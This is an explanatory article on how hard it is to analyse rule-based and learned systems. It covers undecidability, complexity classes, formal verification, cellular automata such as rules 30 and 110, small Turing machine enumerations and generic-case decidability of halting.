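# Computational tractability of analysing complex rule-based and learned systems

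## What it means to analyse a system of rules

A rule system is any system whose next state or output follows from explicit rules. Examples include computer programs, logic circuits, cellular automata (grids of cells that all update by one fixed local rule) and neural networks once training has fixed their weights. Analysing such a system means establishing facts about its behaviour, such as that it never reaches a dangerous state. The analysis is tractable if the time and memory it takes grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as n² or n³ for a system with n parts. In theoretical computer science, computability theory studies which problems algorithms can solve at all, and complexity theory studies how much time and memory they need.

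Someone who has a system's complete rules may still be unable to work out what it will eventually do. Consider a program that counts upwards through the whole numbers and prints a digit each time it finds two primes that differ by two, such as 3 and 5, 5 and 7, or 11 and 13. A beginner could write it in a dozen lines. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) uses this program as an example. Whether the program will always print another digit depends on whether there are infinitely many such pairs, which mathematicians did not know when the paper was written. If the pairs did run out, the program would go on testing larger numbers forever. It would never be in the same state twice, so an observer could not detect a loop, and from outside it would look just like a program about to print.

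The same difficulty arises in cellular automata. *A New Kind of Science* considers patterns that may die out, settle into repetition or grow for ever, and running one of them for 36 steps is enough to find out which it does. But running a system can only show that an event has happened, not that it never will.

### Running, deciding, estimating and explaining

People who say they want to understand a rule system may want different things. Suppose the system is a logic circuit with 300 on-off inputs and one output, an alarm. An engineer may want to run the circuit by setting the inputs and reading the output. A safety inspector may want to decide whether the alarm stays silent on every permitted input. An insurer may only want to estimate how often it sounds. A designer may want to explain why the circuit behaves as it does, to predict what a changed circuit would do.

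Estimating how often a system does something, establishing whether it ever does it, and explaining why are different tasks, and success at one does not carry over to the others. Running a system on a thousand random inputs is enough to estimate the share of inputs that set off an alarm to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence, however many possible inputs there are. But the same runs would almost certainly miss an alarm that sounds on one input in a billion, so they cannot show that no input sets it off. Checking every input would settle that question, but it would not explain the result if it produced only a long list of correct cases.

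### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually halts. No algorithm solves it in every case. Hamkins and Nenu set out the usual proof, which starts by assuming that some procedure H always gives the right answer. We can then build a program q that takes the text of any program p as input and uses H to check whether p halts when run on its own text. If H outputs yes, q loops forever; if H outputs no, q halts. When q runs on its own text, it therefore halts exactly if H outputs that it does not. H is then wrong about q, which contradicts the assumption, so no procedure can always be right.

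Textbooks usually credit the proof that the halting problem is undecidable to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. Hamkins and Nenu find neither the problem nor the proof there, since Turing designed his machines to run forever. Turing did prove other questions undecidable, including whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. A method for answering that question would yield a method for deciding whether a program halts, and vice versa. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit. The general form of the twin-prime question, whether a program prints infinitely many digits, is harder still. Even a procedure for deciding halting would not answer it for every program.

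A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every instance. Many instances may still be easy, and someone may settle the question for a particular program with a proof specific to that program.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result from halting to any property that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour, meaning the inputs on which it halts and the outputs it then gives. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. The proof shows that a test for such a property would solve the halting problem. For example, the property might be "returns 0 on every input". Given any program p and input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs p on x and returns 0 if that run ends. The new program has the property exactly if p halts on x. With small changes, the construction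 works for all the other properties too.

Rice's theorem applies to what a program computes, not to its text or running time. An algorithm can count a program's lines, or find out whether the program halts within 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. The theorem also assumes that programs have unbounded memory. A neural network with fixed weights that performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed size always halts, and the theorem does not apply to it unless it runs in a loop with memory that can grow without limit.

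### Finite systems and 2³⁰⁰ cases

For finite systems, the obstacle is the amount of computation required. A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no new input, it must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, and from then on it repeats itself. Running it for 2ⁿ steps therefore shows every state it will ever reach, so every question about which states it reaches is decidable in principle. This argument fails for the twin-prime program only because its numbers grow without limit.

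Three hundred bits, less than forty bytes, have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Port notes in *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* that yes-or-no choices about 266 party guests already have more combinations than the known universe has atoms. Three hundred guests have about 17 billion times as many. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ combinations a second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to check them all. It would need as long for the 300-input alarm circuit if the inspector's only method is to try every combination of inputs.

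That figure counts cases, but a good method may not need to check each one. Whether such a method exists can depend on a small detail, as shown by the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from an n-by-n table of numbers. Each is a sum of n! products, one for every way of picking one entry from each row so that no two share a column. They differ only in that half of the determinant's products carry a minus sign. Those signs allow Gaussian elimination, the standard procedure for solving linear equations, to compute the determinant in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the permanent, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

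### Satisfiability and the complexity classes

Complexity theorists sort questions by cost with the help of one standard problem. A logical formula combines variables, each either true or false, by means of AND, OR and NOT. An example is

(x OR y OR z) AND (NOT x OR NOT y OR z).

The three variables have eight possible settings, and six of them make this formula true. It is false when all three variables are false, and when x and y are true and z is false. A formula is satisfiable if at least one setting makes it true. Any logic circuit can be translated into a formula of about the same size, with an extra variable for each gate, so questions about circuits can be restated as questions about formulas.

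P is the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. Whether a given setting makes a formula true is in P, because an algorithm can substitute the values and evaluate the formula, which corresponds to running the circuit. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because a setting that makes the formula true serves as the certificate. For the alarm circuit, the corresponding question is whether some input sets it off.

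coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. One example is whether a formula is true under every setting, since a single failing setting is enough to refute it. Another is the inspector's question of whether the alarm stays silent on all permitted inputs. #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of counting problems, such as how many settings make a formula true, or exactly how often the alarm sounds. Computing the permanent of a table is as hard as any problem in #P, even when every entry is 0 or 1. An efficient way to count the settings that make a formula true would also settle satisfiability, since a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its count is zero.

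Explanation has no complexity class of its own. The closest equivalent is a short proof that a property holds for all inputs. If every formula that is true under all settings of its variables had a proof short enough to check in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

*Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, in Eurasia Review, describes a route-planning record that shows how much harder it can be to prove a route is the shortest than to check its length. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone could check that length, but proving that no shorter trip existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer.

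Satisfiability is NP-complete, meaning it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it. A fast algorithm for satisfiability would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. 3-SAT, the version in which the formula is an AND of clauses with three variables each, like the example above, is also NP-complete. A problem is coNP-hard if every problem in coNP translates efficiently into it.

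### What the hardness results assume

Most hardness results for analysis problems are conditional. They show that a polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would make P equal to NP, and then assume that P ≠ NP. That assumption was still unproven on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow reviewed its standing in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) and predicted that no human or machine would prove it in Fortnow's lifetime. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, disagrees about the timing. Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), and a day later described a new feeling that a proof "is not far" in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

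In October 2026 OpenAI disproved two assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP: the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a stronger form of it. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow had thought it unlikely that anyone would soon disprove assumptions of this sort, including the stronger form. He describes the new algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It decides whether a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable, and even counts the solutions, in a time whose main factor is 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n). That grows more slowly than any 2^(cn) but far faster than any polynomial, so the result does not disprove P ≠ NP. At n = 300, with logarithms to base 2 and the unknown constant set to 1, the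 exponent is about 318, which is worse than trying every case. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow expects that in practice the algorithm will never beat conflict-driven clause learning, an established method for solving satisfiability problems.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. This is the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It leaves P ≠ NP itself open because, as Computational Complexity explains, ordinary programs can do more with bits than add and multiply, and may have shortcuts that algebraic circuits lack.

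### Worst case and typical case

All of these classes concern the worst case, the hardest instance of each size, which someone checking a particular circuit may never meet. Fortnow remarks in Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) that satisfiability algorithms have improved so much that people who do not go looking for hard problems will rarely hit one they cannot solve. This is compatible with P ≠ NP, which concerns only the worst case.

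"Rarely" in that remark refers to whatever problems people happen to bring to a computer, and nobody has written that distribution down. A mathematical claim about the typical case is a claim about almost all instances drawn from a stated distribution, so it has no meaning without one. For example, almost every formula with 300 variables and 30 random three-variable clauses is satisfiable, but almost none is with 3,000 such clauses. Whether the typical formula with 300 variables is satisfiable therefore depends on the number of clauses and how they are drawn. For Turing machines (simple model computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape) with random rules, what is typical also depends on the details of the machine model. A typical-case guarantee also no longer holds when the inputs come from an adversary who is searching for the exceptions.

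### Specifications and verifiers

To prove that a system behaves well, one first has to define good behaviour. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, such as "whenever both temperature sensors read above 90 degrees, the alarm sounds". Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification on every permitted input. For a logic circuit, one can write a formula that is true exactly when the input is permitted and the output breaks the specification, then use a satisfiability solver to search for an input that makes the formula true. The circuit fails on any such input. If none exists, the circuit meets its specification. The proof is only as useful as the specification, and no proof checker can determine whether the specification matches what its author meant.

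A verifier is sound if it never approves a false property, and complete if it reaches a verdict on every instance. A verifier that rejected everything would meet both definitions, so users also want its rejections to be correct. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can meet all three requirements for programs with unbounded memory. An exhaustive check can meet them for finite systems, but it may have to cover 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical tools therefore often keep soundness and give up completeness, so they sometimes answer "unknown".

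Interval arithmetic, a common technique for numerical systems, illustrates how a verifier can return "unknown" for a property that is true. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and the specification requires that x − x never exceed ½. The true value is always 0, but a verifier that tracks only ranges subtracts one range from the other, finds that the result lies between −1 and 1, and cannot prove the property. If it splits the range at ½ and treats each half separately, both halves give a result between −½ and ½, which proves the property. Verifiers for neural networks, including those that researchers have applied to the aircraft collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu, can gain precision by splitting in much the same way. However, halving every range once in a system with 300 inputs produces 2³⁰⁰ pieces to check.

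## Cellular automata and tiny programs: how often simple rules resist prediction

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, that all update at once. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. A rule's number is its eight outputs read as a binary number, with black as 1 and white as 0, and the outputs listed in order from the colouring 111 down to 000. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who introduced this numbering, explains in Pioneer Works' *Picture This* that Rule 30 has the outputs 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

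Rule 90 makes a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. It makes a cell black in two cases: if its left neighbour was black and both the cell and its right neighbour were white, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two was black. The first four steps from a single black cell are as follows.

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
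|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 produces a pattern of triangles nested within triangles. The centre column of rule 30's pattern begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and nobody has found a regularity in it. According to Wolfram Science, the online edition of Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the program Mathematica took its random bits from this column from its first release, using a row a few hundred cells wide.

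### A shortcut for rule 90 and none for rule 30

If rule 90 starts from a single black cell, anyone can find the colour of a later cell without filling in the rows above it. The cell x places to the right of the centre at step t is white if t + x is odd. Otherwise, with k = (t + x)/2, the cell is black exactly when the binomial coefficient "t choose k" is odd, which happens exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k does. At step 1,000,000, for example, the cell 48,576 places to the right has k = 524,288, or 2¹⁹. One million also has a 1 in that place, so the cell is black. This calculation compares two 20-digit binary numbers, while filling in the pattern row by row would take about a trillion cell updates.

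The shortcut exists because rule 90 is additive. To find the pattern that grows from two black cells, overlay the patterns that each would produce alone and make a cell black where exactly one of them is black. The shortcut therefore works from any starting row, even a random one, from which rule 90 produces what looks like noise. After 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps, each cell's colour depends on only two cells of the starting row, the ones 1,048,576 places to its left and right.

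Rule 30 is not additive. Wolfram spent a huge amount of time looking for a procedure that would give the colour of any cell directly, and made little progress. Some small shortcuts exist. For example, a short computation shows whether a cell lies outside the triangle that the pattern can reach, in which case it must be white. Wolfram calls this "superficial" reducibility. *A Dissection of NKS* (2013), a personal summary of Wolfram's book, lists rule 30 as irreducible because no shortcut program is known. That is a reasonable guess, but failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Someone who didn't know about binomial coefficients might also have failed to find the shortcut for rule 90.

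### How many rules look complex

From a single black cell, about two-thirds of the 256 rules produce a pattern of fixed size, according to Wolfram's census. The rest produce patterns that grow forever, and somewhat more than half of those patterns are repetitive. Another 24 rules give nested patterns, for which quick procedures exist. Wolfram counts 10 rules whose patterns look random, in three basic forms. Rule 110, which produces moving structures on a regular background, is also hard to predict, as are its three equivalents (its mirror image, its colour reversal and the two combined). That makes 14 hard cases out of 256 rules, or about 5 per cent. Merging such equivalents leaves 88 fundamentally different rules, according to MathWorld's *Elementary Cellular Automaton*. Four of these are hard cases.

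The share of simple rules that produce randomness varies widely between families of rules, so any general figure would depend on which family is counted. In totalistic rules, a cell's next colour depends only on the total of the colours around it. Of the 64 such rules with two colours and a neighbourhood of five cells, Wolfram found 13 that show randomness, about a fifth. With three colours and a neighbourhood of three, Wolfram Science reports that about 85 per cent of the rules end up quite regular. Mobile automata, in which only one active cell updates at a time, produce randomness much more rarely. Wolfram Science's *Page 74* describes a search through perhaps 50,000 rules before one produced comparable randomness.

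All these counts also depend on how the patterns look, which can be misleading. Wolfram gives the example of a cellular automaton whose successive rows are the decimal digits of the powers of 2. The digits look disorderly, and running the automaton to row n takes about n² operations, but repeated squaring computes the same row in about n(log n)³. For n = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors, that is a few billion operations instead of a trillion. Wolfram accepts that such systems exist but strongly suspects that they are very rare.

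### Irreducibility and the Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram drew two general claims from these experiments. The first is that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict what they will do without going through almost as many steps of computation as the systems themselves take. The second, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equivalent sophistication, at what is essentially the highest level possible. The second claim is meant to explain the first, because a computer that tries to predict such a process is no more sophisticated than the process and so has no general way to reach the result in far fewer steps.

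The Principle is hard to test. Wolfram Science describes it as partly a law of nature, partly an abstract fact and partly a definition, and Wolfram concedes that even proofs of universality for a wide range of systems would not establish it in full. If it is broadly right, it matters for engineering. Wolfram remarks that engineers have tended to rely on reducible systems, because they build machines from elements whose behaviour they can predict with something like a simple formula. He expects more advanced technology to use systems with increasingly complex behaviour, even for simple purposes.

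"Almost as many steps" is mathematically precise only once a step is defined. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* notes that to find one cell of a one-dimensional automaton t steps ahead, a serial computer needs about t² operations, while a parallel computer with a processor for each cell needs about t. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proposed a formal definition under which a system is irreducible if, roughly, every way of computing its nth state has to pass through something close to each of the earlier states. They proved that no computation of such a system's nth state can be faster than simulating it. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), nobody had yet proved that rule 110 fits the definition.

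### What the theorems show about rule 110

Mathematicians have proved more about Rule 110 than about any other elementary automaton. A white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and all other cells stay as they are. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row. Cook developed a proof while working as Wolfram's assistant on his book, and published it in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

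The proof uses small structures that travel across a regular background and collide. Cook arranged the collisions to carry out the steps of a cyclic tag system, a simple model computer that deletes symbols from the front of a list and adds others at the end. Cyclic tag systems can emulate any Turing machine. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives a compiler that turns a Turing machine and its tape into a starting row with a central pattern between two others, one repeating forever to the left and one repeating forever to the right. Therefore, no algorithm can determine, for every such row, whether a given moving structure will ever appear. The proof depends on the repeating patterns, and nobody knows whether the rule is universal from a finite pattern on an otherwise blank row, according to *Rule 110*, an entry in Esolang, a wiki on unusual programming languages.

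Universality concerns what happens eventually, but a user may only want to know the colour of a cell after t steps, which running the rule for t steps always reveals. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that rule 110 can emulate a Turing machine in polynomially many steps. It had seemed to need exponentially many, which would have made it poorly suited to encoding hard problems. In *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), they conclude from this result that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, meaning that every problem in P translates efficiently into a question about some cell of rule 110.

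This limits how much parallel hardware can help. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. If rule 110 prediction were in NC, every problem in P would be too, which most researchers think is false. This result is weaker than irreducibility because it depends on P ≠ NC, concerns the worst starting rows, and leaves room for a faster serial method, such as one that takes t^1.5 operations where plain simulation takes t². *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, goes further than the theorem when it infers that one must simulate each step of rule 110 in sequence "without shortcuts".

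A cellular automaton can have a P-complete prediction problem and still allow shortcuts from some starting rows. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) gives an example that takes n² steps, or n to any chosen higher power, to carry out n steps of a Turing machine. When the starting row encodes the machine, someone who knows the encoding can run the machine directly. In the n² case, this takes a thousand steps where the automaton takes a million.

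Small changes to a rule can also affect whether parallel hardware speeds up prediction. In a freezing automaton, a cell that has changed can never change back. Predicting any one-dimensional freezing automaton is in NL, a class inside NC, so parallel hardware helps. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) shows that one way of extending a freezing majority rule, under which cells follow the majority of their neighbours, to a two-dimensional grid makes prediction P-complete, and therefore probably outside NC.

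### Coarse descriptions of irreducible rules

People who use a prediction rarely need to know the colour of every cell. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether a coarser version of a complex automaton might follow a rule of its own. They grouped the cells into blocks of N and assigned one symbol to each possible block, deliberately discarding information. The assignment succeeds if running the original rule for N steps and then replacing blocks with symbols always gives the same result as replacing the blocks first and then running some new rule for one step.

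Rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns, has a coarse version with N = 3. A block counts as black if all three of its cells are black and as white otherwise. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Rule 128 has a shortcut, since a cell is black after t steps exactly if the 2t + 1 cells centred on it were all black at the start. So a block of rule 146 is solid black after 30 steps exactly if 63 particular cells were all black at the start. This prediction is exact, but for a random starting row it is nearly always that the block will not be solid black, and it does not cover the complicated behaviour of the smaller structures.

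Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions for 240 of the 256 rules, but some of these predict very little. Rule 110, for example, reduces to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step, only because rule 110 never generates the block 01010 after the starting row. Israeli and Goldenfeld count this as reducing an irreducible system to a reducible one, since rule 110 is universal and they take universality to imply irreducibility. The prediction that this block will never appear after the starting row holds for all time, but it would interest few people.

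The 16 rules for which no coarse-graining was found are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 with their equivalents. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search to blocks of seven cells. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, ways to assign black or white to these blocks, and trying them all at one per millisecond would take about 10²⁸ years. Their program abandoned an assignment as soon as part of it led to a contradiction, much as satisfiability solvers do, and finished on an ordinary laptop. It found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, but none for the 16. Whether those rules have any coarse version is still open, because nobody has a method of proving that none exists at any block size. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, argue that the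 chance of finding one approaches certainty as the blocks grow. If so, large enough blocks would give a coarse version of rule 30 too, though it might be as uninformative as rule 110's.

### Machines that almost add one

Turing machines allow a more precise test than cellular automata, because we can specify in advance what a machine should compute and then look for exceptions. Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026) enumerates small machines that seem to compute n + 1. The tape initially holds the binary digits of n, the head starts on the last digit, and the machine stops when the head first moves to the right of its starting position. The digits left on the tape are the output.

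There are 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and 17 of them compute n + 1 for every n. With three states there are about three million machines, of which 8,934 are correct. Another is right for every input up to 6 but gives 9 for 7. The three-state machines that go longest before failing are right from 0 to 14 and wrong at 15, where one of them gives 20. With four states there are about four billion machines, of which more than nine million are correct. Machine 118050142 in Wolfram's numbering is right for every input up to 62 but gives 72 for 63.

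The failures at 7, 15 and 63 follow a pattern. These numbers are all 1s in binary, so adding 1 means carrying through every digit, and a machine that carries incorrectly is most likely to fail there. The largest input at which a machine first fails is 3 for two states, 15 for three and 63 for four, or 2^(2(s−1)) − 1 for s states. A tester who understood carrying would try such numbers first. The three-state machine that gives 20 for 15 fails again whenever the input ends in four 1s in binary, as one whole number in sixteen does. Fifty random large inputs would therefore expose it about 96% of the time, although the first fifteen inputs do not.

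Other failures come without such a clue. One three-state machine halts on every input up to 41 but runs forever on 42. Two machines give the same outputs for inputs up to 26 but differ at 27, and Wolfram calls the pattern of their later disagreements surprisingly complicated.

### Are tiny machines big enough to be hard?

Six months earlier, in *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation*, Wolfram had used the same kind of enumeration to look for the fastest small machine that computes each function. Proofs that no faster program exists are very rare in complexity theory, but among machines of a fixed size, checking them all can sometimes provide one. The three-state machines that always halt compute about 18,000 different functions. About 13,000 of these machines are what Wolfram calls isolates, meaning that no other machine of that size computes the same function, apart from trivially equivalent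 copies. An isolate is therefore the fastest machine of its size for its function, even if it is slow.

One isolate, machine 1342057, does little more than add small numbers that repeat in a cycle of 16, yet its running time grows exponentially with the number of digits in the input. No three-state machine is faster, but some four-state machines compute the same function, and one of them never needs more than seven steps on large inputs. The exponential running time was therefore due to the three-state limit, not the function. Machine 600720 is harder to speed up. Given the input 34, it runs for 315,391 steps and outputs 2¹¹⁴⁸ − 1, and allowing a fourth state brings no real improvement. Wolfram expects that as machines grow there will be more and more functions that no larger machine can speed up significantly, though the enumerations do not prove this.

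On Hacker News, a commenter called soganess objected that the machines in the study may be too small for hard problems, much as random logical formulas with few clauses are easy to satisfy. The machines are indeed very limited, and none with up to four states can double a number in this set-up, let alone square it. But abetusk pointed out in reply that the number of states doesn't limit the tape, so a long, carefully prepared input can make up for a tiny rule.

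Rule 110 supports the reply, since its table has only eight entries but its starting rows can encode any problem in P. The reply applies less well to the enumerations, which run the machines on plain whole numbers that don't encode other problems. Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that hardness in complexity theory concerns how the resources needed grow with the size of the input. Any finite list of answers fits into the lookup table of a large enough machine. The enumerations are good evidence that exceptions are common among small programs, but weak evidence of how the computation needed to find those exceptions grows.

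### Proof compared with running

Wolfram argues that trying to prove a machine correct has no "fundamental advantage" over running it, because either can take unlimited effort. The two-state machines are a good test of this claim. Sixteen of the 17 follow one of two designs. In one, the head moves left from the last digit, turning each 1 into a 0, until it meets a 0. It turns that 0 into a 1, switches to the second state and moves right over the 0s until it leaves the number. In the other, the head passes over the 1s on the way out and turns them into 0s on the way back. Each design leaves one of the machine's four instructions unused. That instruction can be filled in eight ways, so each design accounts for eight machines.

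Running the first design on 7, or 0111 in binary, gives 1000, which is 8. Runs can check only finitely many inputs, but a short proof by induction covers them all. Every whole number, written in binary with a spare 0 in front, ends in a 0 followed by m 1s, where m may be zero. The machine is correct if it always turns this ending into a 1 followed by m 0s. For m = 0 it does, since the head turns the final 0 into a 1, moves right and stops. If the machine is correct for some m, it is also correct for m + 1. On a number ending in m + 1 ones, the first move turns the last 1 into a 0 and leaves the head, still in its first state, at the end of a run of m ones. By assumption, the machine handles that run correctly and the head comes out on the right in its second state. The head then passes over the 0 it wrote first and stops. By induction, the machine is correct for every m. Wolfram generated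 proofs by induction for all 17 machines with an automatic theorem prover.

His remark applies to the search, not the result. Nobody can say in advance how long it will take to find a bug in an unfamiliar machine or a proof that it is correct. Running the machine will eventually reveal any wrong output, but will never end if there is no bug. A search for a proof can succeed only if there is no bug, and even then a proof may not exist. By alternating between the two, a computer can settle every machine that either gives a wrong output somewhere or has a proof of correctness. This still leaves some machines unsettled, such as those that fail only by running forever. People have made a lot of progress with small enough machines, though, and have determined which five-state machines halt on a blank tape.

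A proof can also succeed when the behaviour as a whole stays unpredictable. Wolfram studied three-colour cellular automata that should turn a block of n coloured cells into a block of 2n. Some first fail at n = 14, 24 or 32. One that seems to work takes about 9n steps to settle, with random-looking fluctuations that nobody can predict in detail. Its pattern has a white boundary that either stays still or moves left, so the pattern can never spread beyond it. Inside the boundary, only two colours occur, and they follow elementary rule 122. The boundary could stop moving for good only if the pattern inside died out, which cannot happen because rule 122 always turns a white cell with a black neighbour black. The boundary therefore keeps advancing until the pattern settles, and the automaton doubles every block. Another of these automata settles in about 7.16n steps, with similar fluctuations.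 Wolfram ran it up to n = 100,000 without a failure, but has no proof that it will never fail.

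## Turing machines with random rules: why the answer depends on the model

Wolfram could check every small Turing machine because there were only a few thousand or a few billion of them. For larger machines, one can ask instead what share of all n-state machines an algorithm can analyse, and how that share changes as n grows. *The Halting Problem Is Decidable on a Set of Asymptotic Probability One* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) gives a polynomial-time procedure that correctly decides the halting problem for a share of machines that tends to 100 per cent. This is consistent with undecidability, because the procedure gives no answer for the rest.

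A set of inputs is generic if its share of all inputs of size n tends to 1, and negligible if that share tends to 0. Generic-case complexity measures how hard a problem is on a generic set and ignores the rest. The 2003 algebra paper *Generic-case complexity, decision problems in group theory and random walks* introduced it. Miasnikov and Ushakov (2016) stress in *Generic Case Completeness* that it differs from average-case complexity. For example, if a fraction 1/n of inputs of size n take 2ⁿ steps and the others take n, the average time is exponential although the typical input is easy.

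Post's correspondence problem is undecidable, but a typical input can be easy. Given a list of pairs of words, the problem asks whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, makes the first words joined together spell the same text as the second words. Any solution has to start with a pair in which one word is the beginning of the other, so the answer is no for every list without such a pair. Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Report on Generic Case Complexity*, point out that random lists hardly ever contain one. By their bound, at most 0.04 per cent of lists of 20 pairs do, if the words have up to 20 letters from a two-letter alphabet.

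### Counting the programs

Hamkins and Miasnikov's machines read and write 0s and 1s on a tape that has a left end but no right end. At the start, the head is on the leftmost cell and every cell holds a 0. A program with n states gives, for each of the 2n combinations of a state and a symbol, a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state, which is one of the n states or a separate halt state. That makes 2 × 2 × (n + 1) = 4(n + 1) possible instructions for each combination, and so (4(n + 1))^(2n) programs. There are 20,736 programs with two states and about 7 × 10³² with ten.

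Some of these programs have no instruction that leads to the halt state, so they can never halt. Each of their 2n instructions has 4n options instead of 4(n + 1), so their share is

(4n)^(2n) / (4(n + 1))^(2n) = (n/(n + 1))^(2n) = 1/(1 + 1/n)^(2n).

Since (1 + 1/n)ⁿ tends to e, this share tends to 1/e², or about 13.5 per cent. It is already 14.9 per cent at ten states. Reading the program once is enough to recognise these cases.

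### The head as a random walker

Hamkins and Miasnikov settle almost all the other programs by running each one until it halts, falls off the tape by trying to move left from the first cell, or enters a state for the second time. One of these must happen within n steps. A machine that falls off never reaches the halt state, so they count it as not halting. If a state repeats, the procedure gives no answer, because the machine may now read a different symbol and behave differently.

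Large machines rarely repeat a state early in a run. After a machine has been through k different states, the next state is equally likely to be any of the n states or the halt state, so the chance of a repeat is k/(n + 1). For a machine with a million states, the chance of any repeat in the first 100 steps is about 0.5 per cent, and the chance of halting is about 0.01 per cent.

As long as the machine keeps entering new states, every instruction it follows is also new. Half of all possible instructions move left and half move right, whatever happened earlier, so the head moves as if a fair coin decided each step. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a random walk on a line returns to its starting point with probability 1, so on a one-way tape the head eventually falls off the end. Half of all machines fall off on the first step and another eighth on the third. By step 100, a fair random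 walk has fallen off about 92 per cent of the time.

To complete the proof, one picks a number of steps k so large that a random walk has almost certainly fallen off the tape by then, and an n so large that machines with n states almost never repeat a state within k steps. The share of machines left unsettled shrinks slowly as n grows. A typical machine first repeats a state after roughly √n steps, and the chance that a random walk is still on the tape after t steps falls only as 1/√t. The procedure therefore fails on a share of roughly n^(−1/4). This comes to about 22 per cent of machines with 100 states and 2.6 per cent of machines with a million.

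### Why the theorem offers little reassurance

Almost every machine that the procedure settles falls off the tape before using any state twice, so it never runs a loop. The share that reach the halt state before falling off tends to zero. The theorem therefore gives almost no reassurance about programs that people would want to analyse, because those have to stay on the tape long enough to do something.

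Even the statement that almost no machine halts depends on a convention, because almost every machine halts if falling off the end of the tape counts as halting. Wolfram's machines finish in this way, since they stop when the head first moves to the right of its starting position. The same proof therefore applies to them and shows that, with enough states, almost all of them stop on any given input before repeating a state.

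Other undecidable questions, such as whether a machine halts on only finitely many inputs, become easy for the same reason. Hamkins and Miasnikov write each input as a row of 1s. Almost every machine falls off the tape after reading a few 1s, so it also falls off on every longer input and can halt on only finitely many inputs.

### Machines with two-way tapes

The proof still works with a larger alphabet or several parallel tapes. It even works on an infinite plane of cells if a single cell is broken and stops the machine, because a random walk in two dimensions also reaches every cell eventually. In three dimensions a random walk may never return, so the argument fails.

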